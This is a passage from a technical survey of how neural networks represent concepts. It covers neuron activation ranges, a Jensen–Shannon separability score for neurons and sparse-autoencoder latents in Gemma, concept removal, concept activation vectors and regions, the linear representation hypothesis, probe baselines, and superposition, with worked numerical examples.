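The range of a neuron's activations for one concept can include many of its activations for another, even when the two distributions look clearly different on a plot. Suppose both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the other concept's mean is two standard deviations above the target's. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the target's mean ends half a standard deviation above the other concept's mean, so it includes 69% of the other concept's activations. With means three standard deviations apart, it still includes 31%. A range of one standard deviation either side would include only 16% in the first case, but would also miss about a third of the target's activations.

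The precision of masking also depends on the layer. When Haider and colleagues masked activation ranges in GPT-2's third layer, the target emotion lost 51 points and the other emotions lost an average of 56. In the last layer, the target lost 57 points and the others 4.5. Masking whole neurons in the last layer was almost as precise, with losses of 57 and 6 points, because this test masked only 20% of the neurons.

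Classes are most likely to have separate activation ranges in the last layer, because the model is about to output a different word for each. Separate ranges there may therefore reflect the possible answers more than the concepts in the text. A stronger test would check whether a concept the prompt doesn't ask about, such as sports when the task is to name the emotion, also has its own range.

### A score for separability

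In Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, the idea of ranges becomes a measurement. It compares the full distribution of a unit's activations for each concept, where a unit is either a neuron or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. With *k* concepts, let $f_i$ be the distribution for concept *i* and let *M* be the average of the *k* distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

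$$\text{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i),$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, in bits. If every concept has the same distribution, averaging them changes nothing and the divergence is zero. If no two concepts ever produce the same activation, it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 k$. The score for one unit rescales this to run from 0 to 1,

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 k}},$$

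and the score for a layer is the average over all its units.

Suppose we sort a neuron's activations into low, middle and high. Concept A gives proportions of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and concept B gives (0, 0.2, 0.8). Their average is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which has an entropy of 1.52 bits, while A and B each have an entropy of 0.72 bits. The divergence is 1.52 − 0.72 = 0.8 bits. With two concepts the maximum is 1 bit, so the score is √0.8, or 0.89. If even the low activations are above zero, the neuron activates for every input with either concept, so it would be classed as shared in a yes-or-no count. The score is high because the neuron's activation level identifies the concept for 80% of these inputs.

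Taking the square root makes modest separation look larger. When all concepts are equally likely, the divergence equals the information that one activation gives about which concept is present, so squaring a unit's score gives the share it supplies of the information needed to identify the concept. A unit that scores 0.4, for example, supplies only 16%.

### Results for Gemma

Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and to sparse autoencoders trained on its activations. They first computed a simpler measure of overlap. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest mean activation, then divided the number of units on every concept's list by the number on at least one. For four parts of speech (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the overlap was about 38% in the model itself, about 18% in an autoencoder with roughly 16,000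 latents, and lower still in one with 65,000. Some of this decline is expected, because lists of 80 units tend to share fewer units by chance when they are drawn from a larger pool.

The separability scores showed the same order on all five collections. The last of these asks for the type of a named thing, such as a person or a place:

| | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named things |
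|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 latents, about 116 active at once | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 latents, about 93 active at once | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results. Its neurons scored between 0.29 and 0.44, and latents scored between 0.60 and 0.72.

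Gemma's neurons were likely to do badly in this comparison because they are coordinates of the residual stream, where concepts have little reason to line up with single axes. Latents scored better than those axes at matching these labels, but this comparison doesn't show how latents would compare with neurons inside a layer, where concepts may line up better with single axes.

### Removing concepts from Gemma

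The researchers next asked whether higher separability makes a concept easier to remove without affecting others. They measured precision as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts, and did the same for confidence, the probability the model gives to an answer. They made all edits in the last layer, at the token where the model outputs its label.

Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), multiplies each activation by the probability that it did not come from the target concept. In the example with low, middle and high activations, removing concept A would set low activations to zero, since only A produces them. It would halve middle activations, which are equally likely under A and B, and leave high activations unchanged.

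Five collections, four autoencoders and two measures of precision make 40 comparisons between latents and Gemma's own neurons. Fereidouni and colleagues report the totals for three of the methods below, and the totals for adaptive dampening and range masking follow from their results in the same way:

| Method | What it does to a unit | Comparisons in which latents did better |
|---|---|---|
| AURA | Scales down all its activations by how well the unit detects the target | 40 of 40 |
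| APP | Scales down each activation by how likely it is to come from the target | 38 of 40 |
| Adaptive dampening | Scales down activations in the target's range, most strongly near the mean | 29 of 40 |
| Range masking | Sets activations in the target's range to zero | 22 of 40 |
| Full masking | Sets all its activations to zero | 19 of 40 |

The two methods that gained most from latents use the other concepts' activations as well as the target's. On DBpedia, APP lowered accuracy on the target class by 12.6 points when applied to neurons and by 41.1 points when applied to the larger autoencoder's latents. Accuracy on the other classes fell by about 1 point in both cases.

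Range masking was barely better than full masking. Knowing the range of a concept's activations is evidently not enough to remove that concept without affecting others, because other concepts may produce activations in the same range.

The full-masking results also count against the idea that each latent stands for one concept. In the larger autoencoder, silencing the most active latents for one part of speech lowered accuracy by 67.6 points both for that part of speech and for the others. On AG News, masking also damaged every topic, since confidence fell by 43.4 points for the target topic and 42.8 for the others. Accuracy fell by 67.4 points for the target but only 7.1 for the others, because the model still usually ranked the right answer first for those topics.

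Greater precision sometimes came with a larger increase in perplexity. In DeepSeek-R1, applying APP to latents raised perplexity more than applying it to neurons on all five collections. For parts of speech, the increase was 7.1 with latents and 0.27 with neurons.

### Whether the score favours sparse units

A special rule in the definition gives a unit a score of 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. This makes sense for a latent that responds to every sports story and nothing else, but a latent that responds to only one sports story gets the same score. Suppose there are two topics with 1,000 stories each, and a latent activates for just one story. The rule gives it a score of 1. If its zeros counted as activations, its distributions for the two topics would be nearly identical and its score would be about 0.02.

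This problem affects latents much more than neurons. Gemma's neurons are active for every input, whereas an average latent in the larger autoencoder is active about 0.14% of the time (93 out of 65,000). Such a latent would activate on about 170 of the 120,000 training stories in AG News. Few latents with that many activations would activate on only one topic by chance. However, many latents activate less often than average, and a distribution estimated from a few dozen activations is noisy. Noise makes two distributions look more different than they are, which raises the score.

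Fereidouni and colleagues do not control for this. In the removal experiments, they exclude a latent for any concept where it activates on fewer than 10% of the inputs, but they describe no such filter for the score. They also do not recalculate the score with shuffled labels, which would show how high it gets by chance.

They compare autoencoders of the same size but different sparsity, and the sparser one scores higher in all ten comparisons. They conclude that sparsity makes concepts more distinct, but the sparser autoencoders would also score higher if the score simply favoured rarely active units.

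Earlier results make the simplest version of this objection, that greater sparsity automatically raises the score, unlikely. In the preprint of the study, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) also tested film reviews, which the published version replaced with parts of speech and named things. On one set of reviews, the score fell by 18% when the average number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55. On the other, it fell by 11.5% when the number dropped from 48 to 15.

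The removal experiments are a better check, because a score that measures real separation should predict how precisely a concept can be removed. Fereidouni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the score and the average precision of the four partial methods. But they pooled neurons, which have low scores and low precision, with latents, which have higher values of both. That difference between the two groups could produce a correlation even if the score didn't help predict which autoencoder is better.

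Comparing autoencoders of the same size removes that difference. The sparser one always has the higher separability score, but the less sparse one allowed more precise removal in 27 of 40 comparisons with APP and AURA. The filter may partly explain this, since it leaves fewer usable latents in a sparser autoencoder. Even so, higher separability didn't usually bring more control, so the score is more convincing as evidence that latents differ from residual-stream neurons than as a way to rank autoencoders.

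### Dependence on categories and axes

The score also depends on which categories the researchers choose. With the four AG News topics, a latent that responds to both tennis and boxing can score 1, because both count as sports. A latent that responds only to prices would score badly if prices appear in both business and technology stories, even though it has a single clear meaning. In the preprint, the same Gemma neurons score 0.405 for DBpedia's 14 classes but only 0.183 for positive and negative reviews.

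Averaging over units can also understate how well a layer separates a concept. If four neurons in a layer of 100 separate the concept perfectly and the other 96 carry no information about it, the layer scores only 0.04, even though any one of the four is enough to detect the concept.

The score also changes when the axes rotate, because it evaluates each neuron separately. In the earlier example with beds and lamps, both neurons initially distinguish a picture of a bed from a picture of a lamp, so the layer scores 1. After the 45-degree rotation, only the first neuron does, and the score drops to 0.5, although a straight line still separates the two pictures.

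## The view that concepts are separable across many neurons together

If a flat boundary can separate two groups of points, one can still separate them after any rotation. Researchers who look across many neurons therefore don't treat the axes, each of which represents one neuron, as special. They look for each concept in a direction or region of activation space, to which many neurons may each contribute a little.

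### A weighting of neurons for each concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared this view with the single-neuron view on the same pictures. They took the marked images that Bau and colleagues had collected and ran them through AlexNet, this time trained to name objects. For each concept they fitted two readouts to a layer. The first locates the concept in the picture. It converts each neuron's grid of activations $A_k$ into ones and zeros, using the same kind of threshold, $T_k$, as Network Dissection. Then it adds up the grids, giving neuron *k* a learned weight $w_k$:

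$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a value above one half means that the concept is present at that position. The second readout only detects whether the concept appears anywhere in the picture, using a weighted sum of each neuron's average activation. A readout with only one nonzero weight uses a single neuron, so the two views differ only in how many nonzero weights the readout may have.

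The learned weights usually did better than the best single neuron. In the fifth layer, they matched or beat it at locating 75.7% of concepts and at detecting 88.1%. Combining neurons improved performance by up to four times even for colours, which a single neuron might be expected to handle. Many of the exceptions look like training failures, since 103 of the 133 concepts that a single fifth-layer neuron detected better had at most 20 positive training pictures. The best single neuron for "dog" also marked nothing in many pictures that showed a dog, and a score that pools all pictures hides such cases.

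To find out how many neurons a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi refitted the readout using only the neurons with the largest weights. Scene detection came close to its best with about 15 of the fifth layer's 256 neurons, and detection of most other kinds of concept levelled off by about 50. Locating concepts took 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

These numbers describe the readout more than the network. A second neuron can improve a readout just by cancelling some of the first one's errors, as the skyscraper neurons did, so the gain does not show that the network itself relies on 50 neurons for a concept. Locating materials and parts got worse when the readout used more than 8 neurons. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to unstable training. The extra neurons alone cannot be the cause, because the readout could have ignored them by giving them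 a weight of zero.

They also identified the best single neuron for each concept and counted how many concepts each neuron was best for. In the first layer, about 15% of neurons were best for at least 20 concepts at locating and at least 30 at detecting. Some sharing is inevitable because the layer has only 64 neurons and each of the 682 concepts in the locating task must have a best one. The average is therefore 10.7 concepts per neuron, whatever the neurons respond to. Some neurons are also shared by concepts that are obviously related. For example, neuron 66 in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

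In the fifth layer, for 82% of concepts, neurons that located the concept better on their own also tended to get larger positive learned weights. Together with the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues, this suggests that neurons are better than random directions at picking out concepts, and that directions fitted to a concept are better still.

A concept's weights also define a direction, so concepts can be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With the weights for locating concepts, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73). With the weights for detecting concepts, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). Both sets of weights were applied to the same layer of the same network, so "the direction for dogs" is ambiguous unless the purpose of the readout is specified.

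### From a folder of examples to a direction

Locating a concept requires pictures with marked outlines. The concept activation vector, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, requires only a set of examples, and it comes with a test of whether the direction affects the output. To ask whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, the procedure is:

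1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one case, 30 examples of each concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a flat boundary between the two sets.
4. Take the line perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. A vector of length 1 along it is the concept activation vector, *v*.
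5. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations move along *v*. This is the sensitivity,

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ is the picture's activations, *h* is the rest of the network up to the "zebra" score, and ∇ gives the slope of that score along each neuron's axis.

6. Report the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity.

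In the rotated layer with beds and lamps, suppose the score for "bedroom" rises by 2 for each unit of the first neuron and by 1 for each unit of the second. The bed direction is (0.71, 0.71), so the sensitivity to beds is 1.42 + 0.71 = 2.13. The lamp direction is (−0.71, 0.71), so the sensitivity to lamps is −1.42 + 0.71 = −0.71, and a stronger lamp signal would lower the score.

The last step counts only the sign of a concept's effect on each picture's score, so a concept that slightly raises the score of every zebra picture gets the same result, 1, as a concept that decides the outcome.

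Step 3 produces a direction for any set of pictures, including a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep the concept only if the average share differs significantly from one half. This test removed a result in which dots seemed important for recognizing zebras in one layer. But with 500 runs, even very small effects are significant. If the shares vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 passes the test easily.

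The runs also change only the random pictures, so anything else the concept pictures have in common stays in the direction every time. Kim and colleagues give an example, though they don't mean it as a criticism. They sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, and the top three were pinstripes. Concepts that often occur together cause the same problem. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that "beard" and "necktie" get similar directions in photographs of celebrities because both are common in pictures of men.

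The best support for the method comes from an experiment that checked its sensitivity scores against a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption at the bottom, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions, which should make a network fail only if it had relied on them. For cabs, accuracy without captions showed that all four networks relied mainly on the image, and the sensitivity scores agreed. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as captions became less reliable, and the scores changed to match.

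### When a flat boundary fails

A network's last layer has to let flat boundaries separate its output classes, but nothing in training requires the same for other concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose that it places the four animals at the corners of a square:

| Animal | Activations | Stripes |
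|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so the network can classify every animal correctly. But the striped animals sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe would therefore fail to find stripes, even though striped and unstriped animals occupy clearly separate parts of the space.

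Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore don't require a flat boundary, only that nearby points in a crowded part of the space are mostly alike in whether the concept is present. They measure concept density at a point as its average closeness to examples with the concept minus its average closeness to examples without it, where closeness decreases with distance. A classifier that uses the same measure of closeness then draws the boundary of the concept's region, which can curve or enclose several separate clusters. The score for a class is the share of its examples that fall inside the region.

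They tested regions against flat boundaries on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of 200 bird species, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions were substantially more accurate on new examples, and the gap widened in deeper layers. They then compared each method's scores in the layer before the output with the true share of each class that shows the concept. The correlation for regions was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The correlation for Kim and colleagues' sensitivity scores was 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

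This second comparison is unfair to Kim and colleagues. The researchers compared the region score with how often a class shows a concept, which is what that score measures. A sensitivity score measures whether the concept would raise the network's output, and that output may not depend on a feature even if every member of a class has it.

The first comparison is fairer, but its result conflicts with that of the scene classifier, where curved boundaries did no better than flat ones. The number of dimensions may explain part of the difference. In the stripes example, a flat boundary fails because the four clusters lie in a plane. If the layer had a third neuron and placed the animals at the corners of a tetrahedron, a flat boundary could separate any group of them from the rest. The scene classifier has 64 dimensions for ten scenes, which is plenty for flat boundaries to separate them. Crabbé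 and van der Schaar similarly point out that flat boundaries did worst in the deeper layers, which have fewer dimensions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who use concept vectors assume that a single direction can represent a concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* popularized the general form of this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

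Researchers distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all features a network uses are directions in activation space, from a weak version, which holds that some are. Several findings contradict the strong version. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. GPT-J and other language models arrange numbers along a spiral when they add. A recurrent network trained on sequences represents a token's position in nested shells.

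How damaging these cases are depends on what counts as the feature. On a circle, the seven days lie about 51 degrees apart. The direction from the centre towards Monday gives a reading of 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, so a linear probe can still pick out Mondays with a cut-off of 0.8. But the circle has no single direction for "day of the week". Moving on by one day is a rotation, so no single vector takes both Monday to Tuesday and Thursday to Friday. The seven readings also depend on one another, since moving a point towards Monday raises the reading for Tuesday too. Shells are a harder case because, if the points of each shell lie in all directions from the centre, no flat boundary can separate the middle shell from the ones inside and outside it, although a region can.

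The choice of feature can also reverse a result. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a language model that had learned Othello from game records. Probes for whether a disc was black or white reached 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The two features are related in the same way as species and stripes. A disc is black if Black is to move and the disc belongs to that player, or if White is to move and the disc belongs to the opponent, so the black discs are at opposite corners of a square.

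Lee and colleagues object to the weak version for a different reason: no counterexample could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". They propose to state the hypothesis for one network, layer, feature and collection of inputs at a time. A feature $y(x)$ is linearly represented if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{loss}(W a(x) + b,\ y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

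where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations and ε is an error that the researcher fixes in advance. The feature may itself have several numbers. The two coordinates of a day on its circle would therefore pass as linearly represented, although "day of the week" does not lie along one direction.

Stated this way, the hypothesis holds in some cases and not in others, and researchers have begun to study which. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent a relation linearly when its two terms often appear together in the training text, as countries and capitals do, but not when they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues also note that the mathematical arguments for linear directions apply to a language model's last layer, but researchers usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and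 nobody has yet explained why.

### Which directions should be perpendicular

If concepts are directions, the angles between them ought to matter, since perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other's readings. But at the end of a language model the angles are partly arbitrary. The model scores each possible next token *y* by the dot product of the context's activations, $\lambda(x)$, with a vector for the token, $\gamma(y)$. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, one can choose any invertible matrix *A* and any constant vector $\gamma_0$ and replace the two vectors with

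$$g(y) = A(\gamma(y) - \gamma_0), \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x).$$

The new dot product equals the old one minus $\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma_0$. That amount is the same for every token, so the model's probabilities do not change. The angles between vectors do change, because *A* can stretch the space in one direction and squash it in another.

In their first study, Park and colleagues chose what they call a causal inner product, a dot product taken after a suitable change of coordinates. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are an example, since one can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to "roi" without changing the gender. A causal inner product makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. It also links the direction a probe uses to read a concept with the direction one adds to change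 it. In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found the expected directions for gender, translation and plurals, among others, but none for the relation between a part and its whole.

The method depends on pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair can stand for several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also two chess pieces.

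*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to categories such as "mammal", which have no natural opposite to form a pair with. If mammals are a kind of animal, then the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to "animal" itself, so that making something more mammal-like does not make it more or less of an animal. For example, if "animal" is at (3, 0) and "mammal" is at (3, 2), the step is (0, 2), and its dot product with (3, 0) is zero. Sets of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Park and colleagues checked the predictions in Gemma on 957 concepts from WordNet. The published version (Park and colleagues, 2025) added LLaMA-3 and described the shapes more generally as polytopes, which have flat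 sides but need not be simplices.

The main objection is that we should expect unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space to be nearly perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to both studies, reports that the right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where, under the theory, they should not.

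Lee and colleagues apply a sharper form of this objection to the test for hierarchies. Replacing "animal" with a random vector *r* makes the right angle disappear, but this would happen whatever the model had learned, so it doesn't show that the result is special to real hierarchies. A random vector is already nearly perpendicular to "mammal", so the dot product of ("mammal" − *r*) with *r* is about −|*r*|², which cannot be zero. For vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity would be about −0.71. They also cite evidence that whitening, which rescales a space so that its vectors spread equally in all directions, makes random vectors nearly perpendicular even if the concepts are not causally separable.

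The hierarchical pattern may still be real. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near one another in text and finds the same pattern in language models. This explanation does not require exactly perpendicular directions, so the theory of Park and colleagues may give the wrong reason for the pattern.

The freedom to choose *A* also affects what the hypothesis claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If stretched copies of a space count as the same, the ability to read a concept with a flat boundary is a fact about the model, because every such boundary stays flat after stretching. A right angle is not, because stretching can change it. In support of this,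 *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

### What a probe would score anyway

A high-dimensional layer makes even meaningless concepts easy to separate. Suppose that somebody labels *N* pictures "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. If the pictures' points in a layer of *d* neurons have no special alignment, a theorem of Thomas Cover from 1965 gives the chance that some flat boundary separates the two groups perfectly. It equals the chance of getting at most *d* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 64 neurons, this gives:

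| Pictures | Chance that a flat boundary fits random labels |
|---|---|
| 65 or fewer | 100% |
| 130 | 50% |
| 200 | less than one in a million |

Many layers are wide enough for a flat boundary to fit any labelling of the training examples. With 2,048 neurons, for instance, a boundary can fit any labelling of the 400 examples that Crabbé and van der Schaar used for each concept. A perfect fit to the training examples in such a layer is therefore no evidence that the concept itself is separable.

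Testing on new pictures removes this problem, since a boundary fitted to labels assigned by coin toss will be right only half the time on them. The scene classifier's probes and the concept regions were both tested this way. But a boundary fitted to arbitrary labels can also work on new inputs if the labels depend on something the layer already represents.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to check whether a probe succeeds by memorising. In their version for language, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may be succeeding because it can memorise. This is a reason to prefer flat boundaries to more flexible ones, even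 where the flexible ones score slightly higher.

A similar control for the scene classifier would pick five of the ten scenes at random and call that group a concept. It might contain bathrooms and highways but not kitchens or streets. If the network's mistakes (13.54% of validation pictures) fall evenly on the other nine scenes, four ninths of them still land in the right group, so using the network's predicted scene to determine the group would be correct about 92.5% of the time. A linear probe on the 64 neurons would probably come close to that, because a flat boundary can separate any grouping of ten compact clusters in so many dimensions. The average for the 69 real concepts is about the same, at 91.5%. The comparison is rough, since those probes used different pictures, but it shows that such an average need not mean that the layer represents crosswalks as distinct from streets.

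The digit experiment needs the same control. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that go with particular classes, so "loop" is in effect a list of digits such as 0, 6, 8 and 9. A region that encloses those clusters would detect loops accurately, but a region drawn around 0, 3, 4 and 7, which share no such feature, might be just as accurate. The researchers ran a permutation test, which compares a classifier with ones fitted to shuffled labels. Nearly all their classifiers passed, and the exceptions were in two layers of the bird network. But shuffling labels picture by picture also separates the labels from the digit classes, so a classifier for a meaningless list of digits would pass too.

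Another baseline is an untrained copy of the network, with its weights still at their random starting values. Its activations still carry information about the input. If a layer only multiplies its inputs by a random invertible matrix, a linear probe can do exactly as well on its activations as on the raw inputs. Adding ReLU can make new concepts separable without any training. If the tiger, zebra, lion and cow at the corners of their square pass through two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) followed by ReLU, the tiger becomes (2, 0), the zebra (0, 2), and the lion and the cow both (0, 0). A straight line now separates stripes from no stripes. A wide layer with random weights will usually contain neurons close to these two. Shi and colleagues cite a comparable finding that, on several common evaluations, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting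 values scored close to fully trained ones.

A medical example shows why the baseline matters. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5. Linear probes on the layer before the output identified each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned the grading system on its own. But doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were both among the network's inputs. A probe on those inputs, or on an untrained copy of the network, might have identified the grades almost as well. The researchers reported neither test, so we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether training contributed to it.

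## The explanation that neurons are shared to save space

Finding a concept's direction with a probe doesn't explain why that direction involves neurons that other concepts also use. The standard explanation is superposition: the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores some of them along overlapping directions and makes occasional errors when reading them. The errors remain infrequent only if most of these concepts are rare. A photograph of a street contains only a few of the thousands of objects an image network might need to recognise, so most pairs of objects that share a neuron will seldom appear together.

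### The model and the definition

The theory deals in features, meaning whatever properties of the input a network represents, whether or not anyone has a name for them. Feature *i* has a value $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction $w_i$ in activation space. The activations are the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d.$$

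*d* is the number of features and *m* is the number of neurons. The rotated layer with beds and lamps fits this model with two features and two neurons. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* perpendicular directions, so if *d* is larger than *m*, some feature directions must overlap.

Shi and colleagues take their two-part definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and the decoder must recover every feature with an $R^2$ of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and a decoder is any calculation that estimates the feature values from the activations.

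$R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's average squared error to the feature's variance. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does only as well as always guessing the feature's average. The second condition excludes layers that have jumbled their features beyond recovery. This condition allows any kind of decoder, so a layer can pass with one kind and fail with another.

### Two features in one dimension

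Suppose one neuron has to store two unrelated features, each of which has the value 1 with probability *p* and is otherwise zero. The neuron can store them in opposite directions, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder then takes ReLU(*h*) as its estimate of the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) as its estimate of the second. With *p* = 0.01:

| Features present | How often | *h* | Estimates of $f_1$, $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
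| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 0.99% | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second only | 0.99% | −1 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0, 0 |

The decoder is wrong only in the last row, which has probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 0.99. A linear decoder can't exceed 0.5, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in *h* comes from the other feature. The best one estimates $f_1$ as $p + h/2$. That gives 0.51 when only the first feature is present and −0.49 when only the second is.

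The alternative is to reserve the neuron for the first feature and always read the second as absent. This produces an average squared error of *p*, compared with $2p^2$ for sharing, or 0.01 compared with 0.0002. Sharing has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half. (The threshold falls to one third if the decoder estimates the dropped feature as its average value instead of zero.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. This holds for probes that estimate a feature's value, like the linear decoder here, but less often for the probes described so far, which only detect whether a concept is present. For example, a cut-off at *h* = 0.5 would detect the first feature with 99.99% accuracy. A flat boundary would fail only if there were more features and they varied in strength.

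### Three and five features in a plane

Three directions fit into two dimensions at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. In this example, each feature can have any strength from zero upwards, and the decoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction, then applies ReLU.

| True strengths | Dot products | After ReLU |
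|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder reads a single active feature exactly, whatever its strength. If all three features are equally active, they cancel and produce the same activations as an input with no active features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

When two features are active, the layer still contains the information, but this decoder gives the wrong values. If at least one feature is known to be absent, a decoder can recover the correct values by subtracting the smallest dot product from all three and multiplying by two thirds. For the second row, this correctly gives 1, 1 and 0.

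Five directions at 72 degrees form a pentagon, and a flat-boundary probe can fail here too. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so a feature at full strength gives a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. If one feature is active alone at a strength of 0.2, its point in the plane lies inside the triangle formed by the empty input and the points for each of the feature's two neighbours active alone at full strength. Any flat boundary that puts the weak feature on the "present" side must also put at least one of those three points there, even though the feature is absent from all of them. A decoder that assumes only one feature is active could still identify it from the point's angle, which is the same at any strength.

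### How much overlap is unavoidable

For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, with *d* larger than *m*, the squared dot products have a minimum total:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The sum counts each pair twice. To prove the bound, we can put all the dot products into a table with *d* rows and *d* columns. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to *d*. At most *m* eigenvalues are nonzero because the directions lie in *m* dimensions, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least $d^2/m$. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal gives the bound.

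The minimum is 2 for two features in one dimension, 1.5 for three in a plane and 7.5 for five in a plane. All three arrangements above reach it exactly. In the pentagon, the five neighbouring pairs contribute about 0.095 each and the other five about 0.655 each. These add up to 3.75, or 7.5 when each pair counts twice.

In larger layers, the overlap between each pair of directions can be very small. A thousand directions in 100 dimensions have a minimum total overlap of 9,000, but that averages only 0.009 per ordered pair, equivalent to a dot product of about 0.095.

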